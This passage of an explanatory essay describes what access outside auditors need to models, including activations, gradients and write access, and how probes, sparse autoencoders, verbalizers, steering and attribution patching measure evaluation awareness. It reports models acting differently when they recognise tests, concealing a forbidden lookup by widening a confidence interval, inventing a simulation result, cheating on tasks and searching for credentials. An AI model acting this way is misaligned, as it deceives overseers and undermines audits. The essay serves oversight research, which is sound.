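# Which interpretability methods need gradient access, and how outside auditors could get it

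## What an auditor can be given: outputs, activations, gradients and weights

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system to find risks or check claims about it. An "auditor" here is any party outside the developer, the company that trains the model and holds its weights (the numbers, set during training, that define the model). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so auditors depend on the access these companies grant. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that auditors can often only send prompts and read replies, without seeing anything inside the model.

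An auditor's access limits which claims they can honestly vouch for. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests suggest no propensity to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning of this kind would be discovered. Prompts and replies bear mainly on the second claim. The first requires training records and the third requires the company's own logs, and querying the model cannot replace either. An auditor therefore has to work out what access each claim requires before agreeing to vouch for it, and it helps to know which parts of a model a developer could hand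 over.

### From text to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens, and a feedforward block then transforms each token's list separately. Each block adds its results to the token's existing numbers.

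The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model multiplies the last layer's output by one more matrix of weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

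A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. The server already computes every activation whenever someone uses the model, so giving them to an auditor takes hardly any extra computation. The server only has to copy the activations before it discards them.

### How a backward pass computes gradients

Gradients take extra calculation. A gradient measures how much a chosen number, the target quantity, changes per small change in another number. The target quantity can be any single number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of the word "yes" or the gap between two logits. In training it is a loss, a score for how far the output is from the desired one. The usual loss for a language model is the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Interpretability researchers more often use a logit or a probability.

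The crude way to get a gradient is to change each number slightly, one at a time, and rerun the model each time, which is impractical with billions of numbers. A backward pass, or backpropagation, avoids this. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the second of two phases. In the first, the computer runs the model forward and records the intermediate values. It then starts from the target and works back through the same operations, multiplying by the slope of each one, following the chain rule of calculus.

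Here is the procedure in a small network. The network multiplies an input of 2 by a first weight, 3, to get 6. It then applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 6. Finally, it multiplies the activation by a second weight, 0.5, to get an output of 3.

With the output as the target, gradients are computed backwards from it. The output is 0.5 times the activation, so its gradient with respect to the activation is 0.5, which means that raising the activation by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05. The output is also 6 times the second weight, so its gradient with respect to that weight is 6. The ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive numbers, so it leaves the gradient unchanged. The number entering the ReLU is the input times the first weight, so the output's gradient is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with respect to the input and 0.5 × 2 =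 1 with respect to the first weight.

Gradients depend on the target, the quantity being differentiated. Suppose the output should have been 1 and the loss is the squared error, (3 − 1)² = 4. The slope of this loss at an output of 3 is 4, so the gradients of the loss are four times as large as those above. An auditor who may differentiate only the developer's training loss has narrower access than one who may choose any target.

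Gradients are also local, so predictions based on them can be badly wrong for large changes in the input. At an input of 2, the gradient of 1.5 predicts that moving to −2 would lower the output by 6, from 3 to −3. The actual output is 0, because the ReLU replaces negative values with 0. For small changes, the prediction in this example is exact.

According to Baydin and colleagues, computing a full gradient with a backward pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the original function, and always less than six times as much. On a benchmark function with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the function itself, while nudging took about 29 times as long. The gap widens as the number of variables grows. The backward pass does need extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values (the 6 and the 2 in the example) until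 the pass has used them.

### Gradients with respect to inputs, activations and weights

A single backward pass can deliver gradients with respect to all three, but they have different uses and very different sizes.

Input gradients measure how sensitive the target is to each token's embedding. They can help auditors identify which parts of a prompt mattered and search for prompts that make a model fail. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with embeddings of 8,000 numbers each, an input gradient contains 8 million numbers. An auditor who can only submit text cannot easily estimate these gradients by making small changes to the input, because the smallest possible change is a whole token.

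Activation gradients show how sensitive the target is to the numbers at some point inside the model, and researchers use them to trace which components produced an answer. Weight gradients show how to change the weights to raise or lower the target. Training uses them, and so does fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. A full weight gradient is as large as the model itself, with 70 billion entries for a model with 70 billion weights.

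None of these requires the developer to hand over the weights. The developer's server can hold them, run the forward and backward passes, and return only what the auditor is allowed to see, whether that is a whole gradient, a single score per token, or a fine-tuned model to query. An auditor who receives enough numbers can work out some of the weights; in the toy network, the activation gradient of 0.5 is the second weight. Even so, a developer's refusal to share the weights is not in itself a reason to refuse gradient access.

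### Reading activations and writing them

Access also differs in whether the auditor can only read the model's internal numbers or can change them too. With read access, the auditor of the toy network learns that the activation is 6. With write access, the auditor can replace the 6 with a 4 in the middle of the forward pass and observe that the output falls from 3 to 2. An auditor can read activations to find what information is present at some point in a model, then change them to test whether the model's behaviour depends on that information.

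Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built this distinction into a working research service. A researcher describes an experiment as a small graph of computations and connects it to the model's own graph with "getters", which carry values out of the model, and "setters", which carry values back in. In one example, the experiment sets three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, which inverts the meaning of the model's output from "truth" to "lie". The server runs the model and the experiment together, including backward passes if requested, and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save. The service hosts only models whose weights are already public. It shows that the engineering works, but not whether the developers of closed models would offer the same access.

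Activation gradients can partly replace write access. With a gradient of 0.5, lowering the activation by 2 should lower the output by 1, which matches the result of the intervention. The prediction is exact here because the last step is a plain multiplication, but it may not be exact in a real model.

### Black box, grey box, white box and outside the box

The usual names for bundles of access come from software testing and security. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted them to AI and added two of their own:

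- Black-box access: the auditor designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets a limited view of the inner workings, for example embeddings, activations or the probabilities of tokens.
- White-box access: the auditor gets the full system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.
- De facto white-box access: the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly, but cannot copy the weights.
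- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

They argue against purely black-box audits first because there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which prompts matter. Finding no failures is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none, and ordinary test sets tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that set off some behaviour). An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached those answers.

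Deeper access helps auditors in several ways, according to Casper and colleagues. Gradients make the search for failures more efficient, and many black-box attacks are indirect substitutes for them. The attacker optimises a prompt on an open model and tries it on the closed one, or estimates gradients from a great many queries. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed. Internals can also supply evidence that something is absent. For example, an auditor may want to check whether a model panders to its users' politics. With outputs alone, the auditor compares replies to self-described liberals and conservatives, one example at a time. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to tell the two groups apart. If that proves impossible, the model probably has nothing to base the pandering on, though a failed classifier may just be a weak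 one, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. Outside-the-box information helps the auditor decide where to look and trace a problem to the decision that caused it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, arguing that it gives direct evidence about the system under audit, works whatever the system's design and reflects how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, while the case for white-box access is that this minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit, so the two positions conflict less than they might appear to. The case for white-box access is weaker in one respect, because Casper and colleagues reason mainly from what various techniques can do and did not measure how much the added access improves an actual audit. Their more modest conclusion, that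 nobody can interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had, does not depend on such a measurement.

Until recently, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box. Developers have since begun to offer more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

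### Why a single ladder misleads

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access as a combination of a part of the model and something a person may do with it, such as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. These permissions can come in almost any combination, although the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" suggest that each level includes those below it. The paper also warns that talk of a "spectrum of access" risks implying that usefulness rises in step with openness.

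A commercial product already lets customers fine-tune a model without seeing its activations. Tinker, a training interface from the company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune models that run on the company's servers, using their own loss if they want. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* describes how this works. The server runs a forward pass and returns log-probabilities. The customer's computer uses these to calculate the loss and its gradient with respect to each log-probability, then sends that gradient back. The server uses it to run a backward pass through the model and obtain the exact weight gradients. A standard training call returns log-probabilities and a total loss, not activations, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*.

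Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning interface for GPT-3.5 as an example of an algorithm that uses a model's weights remotely. A company can also withdraw this kind of access. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

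Activations without gradients are just as feasible, because a server can copy out activations without running a backward pass. The experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) use this kind of access. Their scale of access starts with the output alone, then adds the logits, then the hidden layers from last to first. It doesn't include gradients or fine-tuning. The simulated auditor trains a probe, a small network that takes the activations as input. This training uses gradients, but only those of the probe's loss with respect to the probe's weights, which the auditor can compute on its own computers.

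The published schemes also disagree about where each permission belongs:

| Permission | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits or log-probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Second level |
| Reading activations | Grey-box in the definitions; methods that use them count as white-box | Grey-box | Third level and above |
| Gradients | White-box | White-box | No level |
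| Fine-tuning on the auditor's data | White-box | Grey-box | No level |
| Fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss | White-box | White-box | No level |

An auditor with "grey-box access" might therefore be able to fine-tune the model, or might see only a few probabilities. Such labels also omit how many queries, how much computing power and how much time the auditor gets. Goyal and colleagues treat queries and computing power as resources in their own right. Charnock and colleagues add time, and define three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine model access with information.

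Specifying the operations is safer. An auditor might ask to read activations after every tenth layer, obtain gradients of any output log-probability with respect to those activations, and replace the activations during a forward pass. The request might cover up to 50,000 prompts and exclude fine-tuning and access to the weights. A developer can then estimate the cost of meeting that request, refuse part of it or offer an alternative, and readers of the audit can see which tests the auditor could run.

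## What can be checked with outputs and activations alone

Auditors can learn a lot about a model without running a backward pass through it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a useful example because researchers have studied it with almost every method that needs only outputs and activations. It also matters for audits because, if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

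### Sampling replies and computing their probabilities

The least demanding method is to send prompts and read the replies. The auditor writes a scenario, runs it many times and counts the failures. If 1,000 independent runs produce none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that scenario is below about 0.3%. This figure doesn't apply to other scenarios, or to real use if the model can tell a test from real use.

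Log-probabilities let the auditor measure much rarer events. The auditor submits a prompt and a reply, and the server returns the log-probability of each token in the reply. Their sum is the log-probability of the whole reply. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005, the model would write it about once in 100,000 runs, and the auditor learns this from a single forward pass. The interface must be able to score tokens that the auditor supplies, not just list the most likely next tokens. The calculation covers only one exact wording, and a model can phrase the same harmful answer in thousands of ways.

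Neither method reliably shows whether a model recognises tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who relied on disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

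The auditor could instead ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test. But *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the question itself raises the idea of testing. The model may also work out the answer only when asked, or answer dishonestly.

### Reading and editing the chain of thought

Many models write a working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who gets the raw text can search it for mentions of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the developer's published report on the model and its testing, gives an example in which a dispensing system was about to release ten times the normal dose of a drug. In its reasoning, the model described this as "a classic agentic safety test" and discussed what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be. An auditor who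 saw only the final action would have missed these remarks.

A remark like that doesn't prove awareness changed the model's behaviour. To test this, the auditor must be able to edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy statement written with the auditing organisation AVERI, reports such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

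The two edits gave consistent results, which is good evidence that the written reasoning affected o3's behaviour. The exact sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. Deleting a sentence leaves the clues in the prompt, so the model may still recognise the test and the experiment may understate the effect. An edit can also change the behaviour because it makes the text read oddly. An auditor could check for this by making edits of similar length to unrelated sentences.

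In pre-filling, a related technique, the auditor writes the beginning of a reply or supplies an earlier transcript and lets the model continue. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large-scale use of it. The researchers took transcripts of misbehaviour, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the finished model and its pretrained version continue them. Cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions were more common in the finished model, while concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common. This comparison requires access to the pretrained model but not to activations. The card also warns that the supplied text may already contain subtle misbehaviour, which the pretrained model would continue.

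All of these methods miss awareness that never appears in the text. Anthropic calls awareness "verbalized" if the model's reasoning or reply mentions it, and "unverbalized" if only the model's internals show evidence of it. Detecting unverbalized awareness from the model's internals requires access to its activations.

### Linear probes

A linear probe requires read access to activations at one or more layers, plus two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. The simplest version subtracts the average activation of one set from the average activation of the other, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *w*. The score of a new prompt with *T* tokens is the average of its activations multiplied by that direction:

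score = (1/*T*) × Σ *w* · *a*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Test prompts average (4, 1) and ordinary prompts average (1, 5). The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). The average test prompt scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, and the average ordinary prompt scores −3.4. The threshold is halfway between them, at −0.9. A new one-token prompt with activation (3, 2) scores 0.2, which is above the threshold, so it counts as test-like.

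Nguyen and colleagues built probes like this from six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Their preferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, meaning that a random test prompt scored higher than a random deployment prompt 81.6% of the time. Random directions scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, so the probe detected more than length. However, the researchers chose the best layer using the same data that produced the 0.816, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

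They then ran the probe on existing tests for deception. It classified every prompt in an insider-trading test as test-like, along with 94.2% of those in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but only 37% of those in a third test, AI Liar. An auditor could use results like these to find and rewrite unrealistic scenarios before relying on them.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two sets of prompts, but that information may not be what the auditor meant to detect. In this study, the probe sometimes scored real users' maths questions as tests because they resembled benchmark questions. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Finding that out requires an intervention.

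### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that the auditor has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into a large set of recurring patterns, called features, without being told what to look for. It is a small network that turns an activation *a* into feature strengths *f* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*), then tries to rebuild the activation from them as *â* = *Df* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this loss small:

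loss = |*a* − *â*|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by a constant λ, pushes most features to zero, so that each activation uses only a few. The auditor then works out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. This requires read access to many activations but no gradients from the audited model, because the auditor can store the activations and train the autoencoder elsewhere.

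The Mythos Preview card gives a good example of what features can add. An earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It ran an overly broad search, saw the answer, and submitted it with a confidence interval it had widened to avoid looking suspicious. An auditor could have found the cover-up by reading the model's reasoning, without activations. The features helped determine whether the search itself was deliberate. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concluded that the search was probably an accident.

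An inactive sparse autoencoder feature is weak evidence that the model isn't representing something, because the autoencoder may not cover everything the model represents. When Anthropic looked for grader awareness in Mythos 5 (signs that the model represents a system scoring its work), it found them with probes and other tools but not with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic suspects that the relevant features were missing or that its procedure for labelling features was inadequate.

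Some versions of the method do require gradients. If an auditor wants the rebuilt activations to preserve the model's predictions, rather than just resemble the originals, the training procedure inserts *â* into the model and measures the loss at the model's output. Stored activations are not enough to train the autoencoder this way, because calculating how the loss changes with *â* requires a backward pass through all the later layers.

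### Turning activations into words

The "logit lens" treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer, multiplying it by the model's output matrix to get logits. This needs no backward pass, but the output matrix is part of the weights. A developer could keep the matrix private by doing the multiplication on its own server and returning the highest-scoring tokens. The result is a list of separate tokens, which poorly expresses an idea such as "this scenario seems staged".

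Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them from two language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The first model, an activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, an activation reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions.

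Training the verbalizer and reconstructor takes much more than read access. Both start as copies of the audited model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, and training changes their weights. The audited model stays frozen (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026), so gradients pass only through the copies, but making those copies requires the model's weights. An ordinary fine-tuning interface would probably not be enough, because the verbalizer has to accept an activation as input. In practice, the auditor could either train the copies on the developer's systems or query a verbalizer that the developer has already trained.

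The training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tools transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. If the tools do transfer reliably, a developer could reuse one verbalizer for several audits.

A simpler version requires write access but no training. The auditor inserts an activation into a prompt to the unmodified model and asks for a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model for the job works substantially better. Activation oracles, which answer specific questions about an activation, use fine-tuning, so they also require a trainable copy.

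#### What verbalizers found about evaluation awareness

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first removed test scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then applied a verbalizer to one token at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader model checked the descriptions for signs that the model was aware of being evaluated. Awareness of some kind appeared in 7.6% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Apollo Research breaks this down into 6.5% unverbalized and 0.8% verbalized. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic, the verbalizer detected awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

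The breakdown in the card comes from the verbalizer's descriptions, although Apollo Research credits the result to both probes and a verbalizer. Anthropic found its probe noisy and only weakly correlated with those descriptions. An auditor with activations but no trained verbalizer therefore could not have reproduced the 6.5% figure.

Anthropic also reports signs that Claude was aware of being tested 16% of the time in a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned this awareness. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. These figures are for Opus 4.6 and are not comparable with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the whole transcript as aware if even one description suggested it. Under this rule, a false alarm rate of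 0.1% per token would flag about 5% of transcripts. They flagged two of 50 real coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check such measurements against what the model actually recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurements moved in the expected direction. Measured awareness was higher on evaluations than in real use, and it rose or fell when they strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of testing. It stayed level or fell when they made prompts more realistic. These results support using the tool to compare tests, but they don't establish 16% as the true rate.

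Verbalizers' descriptions also sometimes include details that are not in the text, and a similar error about the model's internal state would be much harder to spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in general themes that recur over several tokens.

Results for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, give further reason for caution. Anthropic compared a verbalizer, a set of probes and the model's answers when asked how likely a transcript was to be a test. All three distinguished tests from real use, but they agreed only weakly with one another. On test scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores close to those for real use, while the other two measures gave much higher scores. An auditor with only probes might have judged those scenarios realistic.

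Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that reads transcripts using a verbalizer. The investigator found cases in which the model's internals suggested that it saw the situation as a test, but its text did not. The model behaved well in some of these cases and misbehaved anyway in others. In another case, an early version of the model wrote "in my runs v2 wins decisively" about a simulation it had never run. An auditor could have caught the false statement from the transcript alone, because the session had no tools for running code. The verbalizer added evidence that the model internally represented the result as invented. The card gives no rates for these patterns. Anthropic ran the investigator on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model.

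### Changing activations: patching and steering

Testing whether something the model represents also affects its behaviour requires write access.

In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they include a sentence revealing that the scenario is a test. The auditor saves an activation from one run, inserts it at the same place in the other and measures how the output changes. Suppose the model agrees to a harmful request 10% of the time with the sentence and 30% of the time without it. If inserting one activation from the second run into the first raises the rate from 10% to 25%, that activation accounts for 15 points of the 20-point difference.

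Each patch requires at least one new forward pass, so testing every token of a 1,000-token prompt at each of 80 layers would take at least 80,000 passes. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches at once from gradients.

A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the model may still be using the information elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how Claude models plan a rhyme, using a couplet whose second line normally ends in "rabbit". They edited the verbalizer's description to mention a mouse instead, converted it back into an activation and inserted that at the end of the first line. Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse", but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Adding only the difference between the original and edited activations changed Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. The plan may have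 mattered more at another layer or been spread over several tokens.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model writes. The direction can be the same difference of averages that a probe uses. In the two-number example above, subtracting twice the direction (0.6, −0.8) from the activation (3, 2) gives (1.8, 3.6). The probe's score falls from 0.2 to −1.8, which is below the threshold, so the probe now classifies the prompt as ordinary use. The auditor then checks whether the model's behaviour has changed too.

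Anthropic ran this experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. It used paired prompts to make one direction each for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting these directions reduced verbalized awareness and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. As a control, Anthropic also steered with meaningless directions, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These had smaller or insignificant effects.

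The results for Mythos 5 were less clear. Subtracting the direction for behaving differently when observed again reduced verbalized awareness and increased misbehaviour. Subtracting the direction for testing had no effect distinguishable from the controls, and some control directions increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Without the controls, an auditor could easily have attributed the whole increase to reduced awareness. Anthropic subtracted the directions at a tenth of the earlier strength and used only 200 scenarios, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

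Even a real effect can have more than one explanation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi discusses two readings of a similar result for that model. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. The same suspicion would then protect it in real use, and steering would make the model look worse than it is.

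Steering can also work in unexpected ways. When Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in Mythos Preview, the model searched for passwords and other credentials less often because it began to refuse the task. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. An auditor who counted only credential searches would have missed this difference.

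### What Apollo Research and AVERI asked for

In their May 2026 statement, Apollo Research and AVERI use several of these experiments to argue that outside evaluators need deeper access. They reason that models increasingly recognise tests, that this recognition doesn't always appear in the chain of thought, and that safety training may hide a bad tendency without removing it. They ask for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. If a developer uses steering to reduce evaluation awareness in its own tests, they say outside evaluators should get a "steerable endpoint", an interface that lets them do the same.

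The case for activations is strong, because text alone could not have revealed most of the awareness measured in Mythos Preview. The statement also instructs evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That assumption makes sense as a precaution, but the experiments don't establish it. The o3 experiment supports a substantial effect in that model, but the effects in Claude models were mostly modest and sometimes hard to separate from the controls. The statement offers no experiment to support its claim that training suppresses signals less easily in activations than in text.

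Gradients are not on the minimum list. The statement mentions them only when it describes the access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends for developers' in-house evaluators. Fine-tuning access, which is on the list, can be granted without them. Some methods that need no gradients are missing from the list too:

| Method | Access it requires | Covered by the requests? |
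|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Raw reasoning text | Yes |
| Editing the chain of thought | Ability to change the reasoning and resume the run | Not listed, although the statement relies on such an experiment |
| Probes and ordinary sparse autoencoders | Read access | Yes |
| Logit lens | Read access and the output matrix | Activations only |
| Natural language autoencoders | Read access and trainable copies, or a verbalizer run by the developer | Not by name |
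| Steering with the developer's directions | Steerable endpoint | Yes, if the developer uses one itself |
| Patching, or steering with the auditor's own directions | General write access | No |
| Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's loss | Activation gradients | No |

For evaluation awareness, general write access looks like the more serious omission. An evaluator who could use only the developer's steering directions could not run new controls or test a different direction, and the Mythos 5 results show that conclusions can depend heavily on the controls and the choice of direction.

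Gradients matter more when an auditor wants to trace what caused a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graphs showed that the model had drawn on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had computed.

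## Tracing causes inside the model with gradients

Several methods use gradients to trace what caused an output. The most elaborate is the attribution graph, such as the one that showed Opus 4.6 relying mainly on its own arithmetic. Each method predicts the effect of a change, either to a word in the prompt or to an activation inside the model, by multiplying the size of the change by a gradient. In principle, an auditor could instead make each change and observe the result, so for every method it matters whether the gradient is necessary or only saves computation.

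### Scoring the words in a prompt

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model recommended rejecting a loan application. The auditor chooses a target quantity, such as the logit of "reject" minus the logit of "approve", and requests its gradient with respect to every token's embedding. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass. For each token, the auditor then multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds the products to get a score. With an embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

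A word that matters a great deal can still score close to zero. If the application gives several strong reasons for rejection, some of the model's internal signals may already be at their limit, so that a small change to any one reason makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline *x*′ and the real input *x*:

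IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *f* is the target quantity, *x*ᵢ is one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states that the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), which lets the auditor check the calculation. If the target is 5 on the real prompt and 1 on the baseline, the scores should total 4. A total of 3 means the calculation needs more steps.

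Choosing the baseline is harder. For images, researchers often use a black picture, but a language model has no obvious blank prompt. An auditor worried about discrimination might use the same application with a different nationality, which is a much more specific test than comparing the application with an empty page. The interface also has to accept embeddings that lie partway between real tokens.

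An auditor who gets log-probabilities but no gradients can delete or replace each token in turn and measure how the target changes. A 1,000-token prompt takes about 1,000 extra forward passes, which an ordinary interface can provide. The results are often easier to interpret than gradients because they come from real edits to the text. But the test can miss information that appears more than once. If the application mentions the applicant's nationality twice, deleting either mention alone may change nothing.

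### Estimating many patches at once

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates activation patching with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In a second version Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The target metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If inserting one activation from the first run into the second raises this difference, that activation carries information about who received the bag.

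Attribution patching estimates the same effect without inserting anything. Call the activation in the run to be changed *a*, and its value in the other run *a* + δ. Taylor's theorem splits the true effect on the target *m* into a series of terms:

*m*(*a* + δ) − *m*(*a*) = *g* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + higher-order terms

The gradient *g* is the slope of *m* at *a*, and *H* holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

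estimated effect = *g* · δ

If the activation is (1, 4) in one run and (3, 3) in the other, δ is (2, −1). With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The method is faster because a single backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model. Two forward passes compute the activations for both prompts, and the rest is multiplication and addition. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for testing all the attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

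The gap is far larger for individual neurons, the single units inside feedforward blocks. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten forward passes a second, the 100,000 patches for 100 layers and 1,000 tokens would take under three hours, while patching every combination of neuron and position would take more than eight years.

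Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its results. An auditor studying the whole residual stream at each layer and token can patch it directly, which is computationally practical and avoids relying on the estimate where it is least accurate. Gradients are most useful for finer components, where the estimate is also more reliable.

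Researchers can also apply the estimate to the connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass, then removed the least important ones. Their method worked better than existing automated methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour.

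### How the estimate goes wrong

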